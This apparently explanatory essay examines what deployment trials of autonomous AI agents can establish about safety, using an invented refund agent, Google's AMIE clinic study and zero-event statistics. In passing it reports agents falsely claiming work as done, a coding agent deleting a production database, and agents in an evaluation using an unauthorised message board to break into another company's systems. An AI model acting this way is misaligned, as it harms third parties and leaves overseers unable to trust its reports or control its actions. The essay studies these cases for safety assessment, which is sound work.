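# What deployment trials of autonomous AI agents can and cannot establish about safety

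## Deployment trials and the safety claims drawn from them

In a deployment trial, an organisation has an AI agent do real tasks for a limited time, with real people or real systems, partly to gather evidence. A decision usually follows, such as whether to keep using the agent with fewer people monitoring it. The result may be summarised in a single line, such as "four weeks, 1,000 cases, no incidents", and people can base much of their confidence in the agent's safety on that summary.

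In an invented case, an online kitchenware shop lets an agent handle refund requests for four weeks. The agent chats with customers, looks up their orders and pays refunds of up to £100 on its own. It deals with 1,000 requests, no case goes to a human, and nobody outside the shop and its software supplier examines the conversations. The shop then announces that the agent has proved safe.

### What counts as an agent, and as a trial

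There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its models, acknowledges this and defines an agent as "an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions". The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of 30 agents, puts more weight on autonomy and the complexity of goals. An OECD explainer, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, distinguishes single agents from "agentic AI", which it defines as several agents working in coordination. A broad definition works best for judging a trial, so here an agent is an AI system that chooses and takes actions through tools or conversation, with limited step-by-step human direction. The definition includes conversation because a customer who reads "you have no right to a refund" may lose money even though the software touched no account.

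*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes how an agent works as a loop. In the shop, the agent reads the customer's message, fetches the order and the returns policy, proposes an action such as a £60 refund, runs any checks its builders installed on the proposal, and then calls the payment tool. It uses the updated account in the next round. Any of these steps can go wrong, and the customer sees very little of them.

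In a benchmark, unlike a trial, the agent works through a fixed set of tasks whose correct outcomes the designers wrote down beforehand. *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used benchmark for customer service, gives the agent an orders database, some tools and a written policy, while a language model plays the customer. A program then compares the final database with the correct one and searches the agent's replies for the required information, as *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains. An agent can still get full marks if it breaks the policy by issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. The newer *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) adds checks for forbidden actions and counts attempts at them even when the tool blocks the action.

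A simulation tests an agent in an artificial setting, however the results are scored. τ-bench is a simulation as well as a benchmark, since its customers are not real. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) examined how much this matters by replacing the simulated customers with humans while keeping the agent and τ-bench's scoring the same. The humans behaved differently from the simulated customers, and *Lost in Simulation* also calls simulated users unreliable stand-ins. A deployment trial avoids this problem by using real customers, but their requests don't come with predefined correct outcomes. Unless someone judges each case, the trial can't show how often the agent was right.

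Ordinary commercial use also involves real customers, but it has no end date and isn't designed to answer a question. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, already treats refunds as a normal job for agents. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) holds a business responsible for its agent just as for an employee, and asks the business to have someone with appropriate experience regularly review the agent's exchanges. A well-run business will therefore collect some of the same evidence as a trial, which differs mostly in purpose and planning.

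European law separates testing from release more clearly. Article 60 of the EU AI Act covers temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulation to gather reliable data, and does not treat such testing as putting a product on the market. The provider must write a plan that sets out the test's objectives, methods, population, duration and monitoring. An authority must approve the plan, although it can count as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days. The test may last six months and be extended once for six more. These rules apply to high-risk systems, which probably would not include a refund agent. A written plan would still be useful, because it would let readers compare what the shop set out to learn with what it later announced.

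### How a case reaches a human

An escalation mechanism is any arrangement that passes a case to a human or stops the agent. A trigger is one occasion when the mechanism acts, rightly or wrongly.

Sometimes the agent itself asks for help. A customer says that a casserole dish arrived cracked, the photograph is too blurred to tell, and the agent hands the chat to a member of staff. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that amounts to escalating if *p*, the estimated chance that the action succeeds, is below a confidence threshold *t*, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds *B*, the sum the agent may spend alone. Suppose the shop sets *t* at 0.8 and *B* at £100, and leaves irreversibility aside. A £60 refund with *p* at 0.9 goes through, the same refund with *p* at 0.7 goes to a human, and a £140 refund goes to a human whatever *p* is. Taken strictly, the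 irreversibility condition would send every refund to a human, since money paid out is hard to get back, so a shop that wants the agent to issue any refunds alone has to make an exception. The estimate *p* can also be wrong. An agent that has misread the returns policy can put *p* at 0.95 and turn the customer away without asking anyone.

An automatic monitor can also intervene. In the shop, a separate program holds any second refund on the same order. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes software that detects when an agent's plan exceeds a risk threshold, sends a summary to a human approver, and suspends the agent until the approver accepts or rejects the plan. The shop could put its £100 limit in the monitor instead of in the agent's instructions. That seems better, since the monitor would hold the payment even if the agent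 had misjudged the case.

A supervisor watching the live chats may also step in, for example by taking over the conversation when the agent tells a customer that faulty sale items are never refundable.

The program and the supervisor are both monitors. A monitor is a person or program that watches the agent for reportable errors, which are errors that should cause a trigger under the trial's own rules. If the shop wrote those rules to cover only overpayments, a wrongly refused refund is not a reportable error, and no monitor is looking for it.

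A trigger can also occur without an error. Anthropic sorted the reasons why people interrupted Claude Code, its coding agent. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, but 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive, and another 7% because the user had already received enough help. When the agent stopped on its own, the most common reason (35%) was to offer a choice between approaches, so many of these stops are a normal part of the work.

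### From a hazard to a published record

Suppose the shop normally accepts returns for 30 days but gives Christmas shoppers until the end of January. An agent might not always take the extended policy into account, a mistake the CMA uses as an example. Before this mistake can appear in the shop's report, a hazard has to arise, such as a customer returning a Christmas present after 45 days, and the agent has to wrongly refuse the return. Someone or something then has to notice the refusal and escalate or record it, and the shop has to publish the record.

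The chain can stop at any link:

| Where the chain stops | What happened | Customers wrongly refused | Incidents in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hazard | The trial ran in June, and no Christmas purchase came back | 0 | 0 |
| No error | Christmas purchases came back, and the agent applied the longer period | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody noticed | The agent refused 20 customers, who took its word for it | 20 | 0 |
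| No escalation or record | The supervisor saw the refusals, thought them strict but correct, and logged nothing | 20 | 0 |
| No publication | The log lists 20 wrong refusals, and the shop filed them under "policy queries" and left them out | 20 | 0 |

Only the "no error" row reflects well on the agent. The June trial would have produced the same zero even if the agent had never seen the Christmas policy. A reader who has only the report cannot tell which of the five rows applies.

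There is reason to think that the later links break often. Failures are hard to notice partly because, as Huo and Pan (2026) argue in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, many are visible only in the trajectory, the recorded sequence of an agent's reasoning steps, tool calls and observations. The supervisor reading the chat sees a polite refusal, but not that the agent never opened the page with the Christmas dates. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests monitors on consequential choices that an agent makes during a long task and never brings to the user's attention. The agent's own account is not a safe substitute for the trajectory. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) assembles 31 uncontested cases of false completion, in which an agent reported work as done when it was not. These cases show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. Human attention also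 wears out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer" and lists complacency and fatigue among the effects of supervising agents.

How often an agent escalates depends on staffing as well as on the agent. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) mentions that customer-service agents at OpenTable, the restaurant-booking company, follow escalation rules whose thresholds staff can adjust when they are short-staffed. A week with few escalations may therefore reflect a raised threshold.

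The best figures on recording and publishing harm come from hospitals. In HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), the inspector general of the US health department checked whether hospitals' systems contained the harm events that its own reviewers had found among Medicare patients. The hospitals had missed 49%, according to the trade news site TechTarget, compared with 86% in a 2012 report. In many cases staff had not considered the event to be harm, often because the hospital defined harm narrowly. Similarly, a supervisor who thinks an agent's refusals are strict but correct may not see any harm to record.

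A companion memorandum, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, followed 94 events that hospitals had captured. Federal or state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of these to an outside body, and they reported 5. They reported another 7 voluntarily, for a total of 12. Because hospitals captured about 51% of harm events in the first place, roughly one in fifteen was reported to an outside body.

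A shop has one advantage over a hospital in finding errors, because software can log every conversation in full, but someone has to read the logs. There is less reason to expect that errors will be published. The *2025 AI Agent Index* found that most agent developers share little information about safety and evaluations. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collected practitioners' complaints for the US standards institute NIST, including that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. News coverage will miss small failures, such as twenty refused refunds for saucepans.

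### Five claims of rising strength

"The agent has proved safe" could mean several things. From weakest to strongest, with the extra evidence that each one needs:

1. The trial was feasible. The shop needs logs which show that the agent, without staff quietly doing the work behind it, handled the 1,000 requests.
2. Nobody recorded any harm. The shop needs a written account of what would have counted as harm, who was looking for it and where they would have put it down.
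3. The error rate lies below a stated number under these conditions. The shop needs to know on how many occasions the error could have occurred, and what share of such errors its monitors would have caught.
4. The agent is at least as safe as the present arrangement. The shop needs error counts for its human staff on comparable requests, which it has gathered in the same way.
5. The agent is safe with less oversight or in wider use. The shop needs evidence from those new conditions, or a tested reason to think that the change makes no difference.

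The largest gap is probably between the second claim, that nobody recorded any harm, and the third, which gives an error rate. The second claim is only about the shop's records, so it stays true however many customers the agent turned away unnoticed, whereas an error rate is about what happened to the customers. Even perfect monitoring would not close the gap entirely, because a count of zero is always consistent with some true rate above zero. Review by someone independent of both the shop and its supplier would make any of the five claims more believable, but it would not turn a record without harms into an error rate.

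Judging whether an agent is safer than staff requires both error rates. If the agent wrongly refuses 5% of valid requests and the staff wrongly refuse 8%, the agent is safer on that measure. An agent with a rate of 0.5% could still be less safe than a very careful team.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends graduated autonomy, under which people relax approval requirements once agents have demonstrated reliability. This is surely better than granting autonomy by default, but the performance data come from a period when the approvals were in place. For example, if a supervisor at a shop confirmed every refund, the shop measured the agent and supervisor together and has not tested the agent without her. A sensible way to apply the recommendation is therefore to relax one requirement at a time and measure performance again after each change.

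The same problem arises when agents are used more widely. Anthropic warns that many of its strongest findings about agents come from a single coding product and may not hold in other domains. Software is comparatively easy to test and review before release, but there is no such test for a decision to refuse a refund. If the shop moves its agent from saucepans to gas cookers, it changes how often errors might occur and also how much harm they can do, since a "faulty" cooker may be dangerous.

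## Establishing what was actually tried

A count such as "no incidents" applies only to the conditions that produced it, so a reader should write those conditions down before doing any arithmetic. Abstracts and announcements leave most of them out. The details are usually scattered across the methods section, the participant flow chart, the appendices and the statement of competing interests, and they fit on one page:

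| Entry | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Version | The model and the software around it, with the date of and reason for every change during the trial |
| Tasks | What the agent did, and which parts of the job stayed with people |
| Authority | What the agent could do without asking: pay, book, delete, or only talk |
| Participants | How many people could have taken part, how many did, and why the rest did not |
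| Watchers | Who watched, what they could see, and how fast they could step in |
| Stop criteria | The written grounds for stopping the agent, and whether they existed before the trial began |
| Outcomes | What the investigators counted, and for how long they followed each case |
| Raters | Who judged the outputs, what they knew, and what else they did in the trial |
| Money | Who paid, who employed the investigators, and who analysed the data |

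This table is best filled in before reading a report's conclusions, with "not stated" wherever the report gives no answer. The kitchenware shop's announcement would get "not stated" in almost every row. A 2026 clinic study of AMIE, Google's medical interview system, is a better worked example because it includes enough detail to fill every row.

### An agent that could talk but not treat

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tried AMIE on real patients at a Boston primary care practice between April and November 2025. Patients who had booked an urgent care visit chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. It asked about their symptoms and history, then offered possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician, plus possible next steps if the patient wanted them. The clinician received the transcript and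 a summary before the visit.

The version row needs two entries. AMIE started on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. After 50 encounters it had become slow because the research infrastructure was short of computing power, so the team switched it to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected "only minimal" degradation, but readers cannot check this because the published results pool patients from before and after the switch. The headline figure of 100 patients therefore covers roughly 50 on each model, and evidence about one version does not automatically apply to another.

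AMIE had little authority. It could not examine patients, read their medical records, order tests or prescribe. It wrote a management plan for every patient, but the team kept these plans for research and showed them to neither patients nor clinicians, so nobody could have followed a dangerous suggestion in one.

Even the handover to the clinician did not always happen as designed. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 patients in the analysis, and in 16 of those surveys they said they had had no chance to read the AMIE material. In those visits, AMIE could influence care only through what the patient remembered and repeated.

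### Who took part and who did not

| Stage | Number | Lost before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent care visits scheduled in the period | 1,452 | People who were ineligible, unreached or unwilling |
| Agreed by phone | 140 | 20 did not complete the consent form, 6 did not turn up for the chat |
| Started the chat | 114 | 7 protocol deviations or technical problems on the patient's side, 5 system failures, 2 patients who met an exclusion criterion |
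| Finished the chat | 100 | 2 did not attend the appointment |
| Analysed | 98 | |

About 7% of the 1,452 scheduled visits led to a finished chat, but that total includes visits by people the study did not accept, so the rest were not all refusals. The investigators excluded mental health complaints, for which nobody had validated AMIE in earlier simulations, and known pregnancy, because of constraints from the hospital's ethics board. Patients had to have English as their primary language and a single main complaint. Clinic staff had already decided that none of these patients needed emergency care.

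That last condition matters most for safety. A medical interviewer's worst mistake is probably to reassure someone who needs emergency care, and the clinic had filtered out most of the people with whom AMIE could have made it. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that, because no participant went on to emergency care, AMIE's ability to handle such a patient in real life "remains unstudied".

The monitoring arrangement also excluded people who had only a phone, because the supervising physicians watched through a video call with screen sharing, which required a laptop or desktop computer. This probably helps explain why participants were younger than the clinic's usual patients. About half of participants were under 50, whereas people over 60 made more than half of all urgent care visits in the period.

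Any trial of this kind should account for the people who started a chat but did not finish it, and here there were 14. A chat that a supervisor stops is not a finished chat, so "no stops among the 100 who finished" would be true almost by definition. The right denominator is the 114 who started. The result still holds for all 114, because the paper gives reasons for the 14 unfinished chats and none is a safety stop. But two of the 14 turned out during the chat to have come about a pregnancy-related or a mental health matter, although the clinic's records gave a different reason for the visit. Screening had let both of them through to an agent that was not supposed to see them.

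### Zero stops and three interventions

Seven board-certified internists from the hospital took turns as what the study calls the AI supervisor. For each chat, one of them watched live with camera and microphone off. They had training and a written list of four grounds for interrupting: immediate concern about harm to the patient or others, significant emotional distress caused by the interaction, potential for clinical harm in the supervisor's judgement, and the patient's request to end the session.

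No supervisor stopped a chat on any of these grounds, but three times a supervisor spoke to the patient during or at the end of the chat. One asked further questions about a possible emergency and ruled it out. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had described the patient's past surgery as upcoming.

So there were no stops and 3 interventions in 100 cases. With so few cases, the intervention rate is a rough estimate. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. That range is more useful than the zero to a clinic that wants to know how often it would need a physician on hand. The intervention rate is not an error rate, however, because only the surgery date is clearly a mistake by AMIE, and the other two remarks may have been ordinary medical caution.

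The study's design also partly explains the low number of stops. As soon as each chat ended, the supervisor debriefed the patient on the same call, with instructions to address concerns and correct any errors. A supervisor who noticed a wrong date, or even doubtful advice, could wait ten minutes and correct it then, and needed to stop the chat only if the problem could not wait. If the patients had logged off straight after the chat, the same supervisors might well have interrupted a few of the same conversations.

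The debrief also affects the satisfaction results, because patients filled in the survey after talking to the physician. Their answers reflect both the chat with AMIE and a conversation with a doctor who had just read the whole chat. The study therefore tested AMIE together with a watching physician, in a role that allowed it to talk to patients but not treat them.

### Outcomes, raters and money

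Eight weeks after each visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output reviewed the patient's chart to settle on a final diagnosis. That diagnosis appeared in AMIE's list for 88 of 98 patients (90%), among the first three entries for 73 (75%) and in first place for 55 (56%).

Eight weeks is a decent length of follow-up for urgent care complaints, but the reviewing physicians were looking for the right diagnosis, not for harm the chat might have caused. The review's only statement about harm is that neither of the two patients who missed their appointments suffered for it. The only hint of harm comes from the clinicians' surveys. In one of the 44 surveys from clinicians who had read the AMIE material, the clinician described preparing with it as "somewhat harmful", an answer that the count of stops does not include.

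The accuracy figures are also partly circular. For 52 of the 98 patients, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, which was often what the clinician had concluded at the visit. Many of those clinicians had AMIE's list available, and in 57% of the 44 surveys they said the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did. Some of the agreement between AMIE and the chart may therefore be due to AMIE's influence on the clinicians' diagnoses.

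A panel of eight internists compared AMIE's diagnoses and management plans with the clinicians' own, without being told which was which. Three of them rated each case, and the study used the middle rating:

| | Clinician's better | Equal | AMIE's better |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of possible diagnoses | 18 | 67 | 13 |
| Management plan | 26 | 47 | 25 |

When the panel scored each plan separately, the clinicians' plans did significantly better on practicality and cost-effectiveness. Safety scores did not differ significantly, but this does not show that the plans were equally safe. Two of AMIE's 98 plans received an unfavourable safety score, and none of the clinicians' plans did. The clinicians also had an advantage, since they could examine the patient, consult the record and read AMIE's transcript.

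To blind the raters, the team cut both lists of diagnoses to the same length, because AMIE's tended to be longer, and used a language model to rewrite all the plans in one format. This worked only partly. Raters guessed which output was AMIE's in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Some of the raters had also served as supervisors. The investigators made sure that nobody rated a case they had supervised, which removes the worst problem, but a physician who had supervised a dozen pleasant, uneventful chats might still come to the rating task with a good opinion of AMIE.

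Alphabet (Google's parent company) or one of its subsidiaries funded the study. Many of the authors work for Google, and the hospital sent Google de-identified transcripts for analysis. Adam Rodman, one of the study's leaders, was a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study period. He also helped settle the final diagnoses and was one of the two physicians who scored AMIE against them. None of this is improper, and the authors disclose the funding and the Google ties. But the people who built AMIE, ran the trial and judged the results overlap considerably, and readers should know this before relying on ratings that call for judgement.

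### What the study did well, and what its authors concede

This is careful work by the standards of AI trials. The team registered the study publicly in advance, which makes it harder to substitute more favorable outcomes later. The hospital's ethics committee approved the protocol, and patients gave written consent. The stop criteria were in place before the first chat. After ten patients, the investigators paused recruitment as planned, and hospital staff read all the transcripts to check whether the supervision was working. The trial then continued with the protocol unchanged. We know about most of the weaknesses described above only because the team reported them.

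The AMIE researchers list further limits. The trial had one clinic, no control group and a "modest" sample. Patients knew that a physician was watching, and people behave differently when they are observed (the Hawthorne effect). The researchers suspect, for example, that participants were less likely to challenge AMIE with claims from the internet. Such challenges can push a language model into giving worse advice. AMIE worked from text alone, and the volunteers may have been unusually engaged in their own care.

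Brodeur and colleagues nevertheless consider 100 patients adequate for their primary outcomes "regarding safety and feasibility". That seems right for feasibility, since 100 of the 114 people who started also finished. Whether it is adequate for safety depends on how rare a failure one needs to rule out, because zero events in 100 cases are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Their conclusion that this use of AMIE "is safe and feasible" therefore goes further than the record allows. The record does support the narrower claim that physicians watching 114 selected, non-emergency patients talk to AMIE never saw a reason to stop it, and spoke up three times.

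### Why the model's name is not enough

Most of these rows describe the agent's surroundings, and *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to think those matter as well as how good the model is. The paper collects 695 incidents, drawn from two public databases, in which a deployed AI system failed in its dealings with people. It sorts them into 12 kinds of failure, such as limited visibility, insufficient control and undetected errors. It also records how autonomous the system was at the time, from low autonomy, where a person took part at each step, to high autonomy, where the agent carried on by itself between check-ins.

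All 12 kinds of failure occurred at both levels of autonomy, but in different forms. An undetected error at low autonomy was typically a false passage in a document, such as the invented references in a report that Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department. At high autonomy, the agent could build on its own error or pass it on to others. One coding agent wrote a login check backwards, so the check blocked the people it should have admitted, and the flaw went out in more than 170 applications.

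The same misunderstanding can have different consequences depending on what an agent is allowed to do. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Wang and colleagues point out that it would have returned a list if it had only had permission to report back. In another case, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and all its backups in roughly nine seconds. It used an access token that was issued for managing web domains but also allowed deletion. An accurate entry under "authority" would have shown this risk, which can't be seen from the model and the task alone.

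The same reasoning applies to AMIE. In the study, a wrong diagnosis stayed in a transcript, sometimes for days, until a clinician saw the patient. If the clinic let the same model send prescriptions to a pharmacy, the patient could receive a drug for the wrong condition before anyone had read the chat.

Wang and colleagues relied on publicly reported incidents rather than an experiment that ran one model on one task under two sets of permissions. Their counts therefore can't show how common any failure is, and the high-autonomy cases come mostly from recent years, when the models were different too. Their general point hardly depends on the statistics, though, because an agent can't buy eggs without access to a payment card.

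They also found that neither database records how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it had taken since a human last had a say, whether there was a checkpoint, or whether anyone could undo the result. Those four facts are worth adding to the authority and watchers rows for any agent that takes actions beyond conversation.

### What reporting guidelines require

Medical researchers have drawn up checklists for what a published study should contain, and two of them cover much of the same information. DECIDE-AI, which Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) set out in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, applies to small, early trials in live clinical settings. A consensus process with 151 experts produced its 27 items. Investigators should state the system's version, explain how they defined and identified significant errors, and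 report every modification made during the study, with its timing, rationale and any later change in outcomes. The experts disagreed about whether investigators should modify a system mid-study. The guideline accepts modifications in early trials, provided they are safe and openly reported.

DECIDE-AI is less useful here because it was written for software that advises a clinician, not for agents that act. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) is a closer fit. Its 50 subitems include the model's name and version, the qualifications of the people who judged its outputs and how much they agreed, the role of the funders, the flow of participants, performance after any model update, and the intended level of autonomy and human oversight.

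The AMIE team published a completed TRIPOD-LLM checklist with the study. The entry on model updates cites the page that introduces AMIE as a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study reports the switch to Flash several pages later, giving its timing and reason but no separate results. This is probably a slip, but it shows why readers should check the cited pages instead of trusting a completed checklist.

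Many studies do not fully describe the system they tested. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, a review of eight studies, found none that reported its prompts in full and only one that mentioned a reporting guideline for language models. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* reviewed 23 studies of kidney medicine, which often omitted details of the prompts and model setup. The AMIE team withheld its prompts, citing the risks of unmonitored medical use. That may be a good reason, but without the prompts, outsiders cannot rebuild the exact system that patients talked to.

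A completed checklist is also weak evidence that a trial was good. Vasey and colleagues warn against treating adherence as a sign of sound methods, and note that investigators can satisfy an item by saying why they did not evaluate the matter. A trial could comply with every item and still have relied on a supervisor who missed most of the agent's errors.

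## How low a risk a count of zero can show

A trial that records no errors can rule out high error rates, and one with more cases can rule out lower rates. The bounds below assume that monitors would have noticed every error. If they miss some, the bounds are too low.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent gets each case wrong with probability *p*, and that the cases are independent, so an error in one makes an error in the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting one case right is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting *n* cases right in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound is the error rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

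(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Solving for *p* gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). An approximation that needs no calculator comes from taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and others (1995) gave the rule for samples of more than 30 and urged surgeons to remember it when colleagues report complication rates of zero.

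| Cases without an error | Upper bound, exact | Upper bound, 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The kitchenware shop's 1,000 clean requests therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, an error rate above 0.30%. If the shop handles 50,000 requests a year, it could still make 150 errors a year. The shop would need 29,956 clean cases to lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, which would take more than two years at 250 a week. The AMIE study had no safety stops in 114 chats, so the upper bound on its rate of stops is 2.6%.

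A larger trial that finds an error can also be better evidence of low risk than a smaller trial that finds none. If the shop had found one error in its 1,000 cases, the bound would have risen from 0.30% to 0.47%. With one error in 2,000 cases, the bound would have been 0.24%, which is lower than the 0.30% for no errors in 1,000.

### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes the trial rather than the agent. It means that if the true error rate were above the bound, a trial of this size would find at least one error at least 95% of the time. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) describe this kind of confidence as a measure of how far the test challenges an unreliable system.

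If an agent makes no errors in a trial of 100 cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is 2.95%. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that its error rate is below 2.95%. Suppose 100 agents each go through a 100-case trial, and 90 of them make errors in 3% of cases while the other 10 make errors in 0.1%. About 4 of the 90 worse agents will have a clean trial by luck, along with about 9 of the 10 better ones. Nearly a third of the agents with clean trials then have a true error rate above the bound. How much a clean trial should reassure us depends on how good such agents usually are, which we can't learn from the trial alone.

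The true rate may be far lower than the bound. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* (Quigley, Revie and Dawson) suggests 2/(5*n*) as an estimate for use in comparisons. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital changed its sepsis treatment and then saw no preventable deaths among 50 patients, compared with a national rate of 1 in 100. The rule of three gives a bound of 6%, while the paper's formula gives 0.8%, which it interprets as a reduction in risk. That interpretation seems too generous, because the hospital would have had about a 60% chance of seeing no preventable deaths even if the change had made no difference.

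### Counting chances to fail, not actions

The *n* in the formula is the exposure, the number of independent occasions on which the error could have occurred, and it is often much smaller than the announced number. Suppose that only 40 of the shop's 1,000 requests were to return Christmas presents after the normal 30 days. The upper bound on the rate of wrongly refusing such returns is then 7.2%, not 0.30%. A trial in June would include no such returns, so it would give no bound.

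Test results may also not be independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several reasons why software failures come in clusters. Several similar inputs in a row may trigger the same fault, an initial failure may corrupt the program's internal state, or conditions may become steadily harder. All three could happen to an agent. If it misreads an instruction at the start of a session, the mistake may affect everything it does afterwards. A hundred correct actions may likewise all depend on its having read one instruction correctly.

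Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions without an error, in 20 sessions of 100 actions each. A rough correction from survey statistics divides the number of actions by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Here *m* is the number of actions per session, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of actions in the same session. It is 0 if errors fall independently, and 1 if every session is either entirely right or entirely wrong. With ρ at 0.1 the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the 2,000 actions are worth about 183 independent ones:

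| Within-session correlation ρ | Effective number of actions | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 0.01 | 1,005 | 0.30% |
| 0.1 | 183 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 7.3% |
| 1 | 20 | 13.9% |

Even a modest correlation raises the bound about tenfold. Suppose that errors happen only in bad sessions, in which the agent gets one action in ten wrong. A bad session of 100 actions would almost certainly contain an error, so 20 sessions without errors can be treated as good. By the usual formula, bad sessions then make up at most 13.9% of all sessions, so the overall error rate is at most a tenth of that, or about 1.4%. The correlation in this case is close to 0.1, and the result is close to the table's 1.6%.

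The correction is only rough, because the same correlation gives a bound of about 0.65% if sessions vary smoothly in difficulty instead of splitting into good and bad. A bigger problem is that a trial with no errors cannot show how errors cluster, so ρ has to be taken from earlier trials or guessed. If neither is possible, it is safest to count sessions instead of actions and accept the 13.9% bound.

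### Runs that end before the error could happen

Some errors appear only late in a run. In a long chat, an agent may forget what it promised a customer earlier, and it may start looking for forbidden shortcuts once the permitted routes have failed. If most runs end before that point, most of them provide little evidence about the error.

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, treats an agent's run as a series of attempts. Any attempt can end the run in approved completion, a safe stop (the agent gives up or asks a human), or an escape (an action that has an effect outside what the operator allowed). A monitor that can stop the agent adds a fourth ending. If none of these endings occurs, the run continues until the agent has used all *K* permitted attempts. The endings compete because whichever comes first prevents the others.

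If the chances stay constant from one attempt to the next, the probability of an escape within *K* attempts is

(*e*/*h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)^*K*]

where *e* is the chance of an escape at each attempt and *h* is the chance of any ending at each attempt. Bouke compares two cases in which escape and completion are equally likely. In one, each has a 1% chance per attempt, and in the other each has a 10% chance. With no limit on attempts, half of all runs end in an escape in both cases. With a limit of ten attempts, the figures are about 9% and 45%. The slower agent looks five times safer only because 82% of its runs reach the limit before anything has happened.

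The same thing can happen in a trial with no errors. Suppose the shop's 1,000 chats had these lengths:

| Turn of the conversation | Chats still going | Upper bound on the chance of an error at that turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 5 | 400 | 0.75% |
| 10 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 20 | 3 | 63% |

The shop can conclude a fair amount about the agent's behavior in the first few turns of a conversation but almost nothing about its behavior in the twentieth, which matters if the agent's next job involves longer conversations.

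Bouke's method for estimating these chances from logs requires investigators to fix the cut-off in advance, regardless of how a run is going. If a supervisor takes over whenever a chat starts to look difficult, the chats that the agent finishes alone will be the easier ones, and their error rate will understate how often it errs.

The choice of tasks can also hide an error. In 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated over an unauthorised message board during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into another company's systems. The evaluation had 898 tasks, of which no model had ever solved 198. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Bouke calculates that a never-solved task was 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. If OpenAI had run only the 700 tasks that models had solved before, it might have seen very little of this behaviour. A shop that leaves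 impossible requests, such as a refund for an order that does not exist, out of its trial may miss bad behaviour for the same reason.

Published evaluations rarely give readers enough information to check them. Of the 102 agent evaluations in Bouke's audit, 79 did not distinguish running out of attempts from failing, and none released everything needed to estimate the competing chances. The exact counts are uncertain because two people coding the same evaluations agreed only moderately on some of these questions. However, resolving every doubtful answer in the evaluations' favour did not change the overall finding.

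### What a prior adds

People usually want to know how likely it is that the agent is safe. The Bayesian approach gives that probability, which the rule of three does not, but it requires the assessor to start with a prior, a probability distribution over possible error rates that represents what was reasonable to believe before the trial. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the trial's results to give a posterior distribution, which the assessor can use to make statements such as "there is a 95% chance that the error rate is below 0.2%".

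Winkler, Smith and Fryback show in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* how much a risk estimate depends on the prior when the count is zero. Their example is a new contrast agent, a substance that patients receive before a scan. The old one caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The new one has caused none in 167, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%.

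An assessor who wants to avoid taking sides might choose a "neutral" prior, but there are several of these and they disagree:

| Prior | 95% chance that the risk is below |
|---|---|
| Uniform: every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely | 1.8% |
| Jeffreys: more weight near 0 and near 100% | about 1.1% |
| Still more weight at the two ends | as close to zero as one likes |
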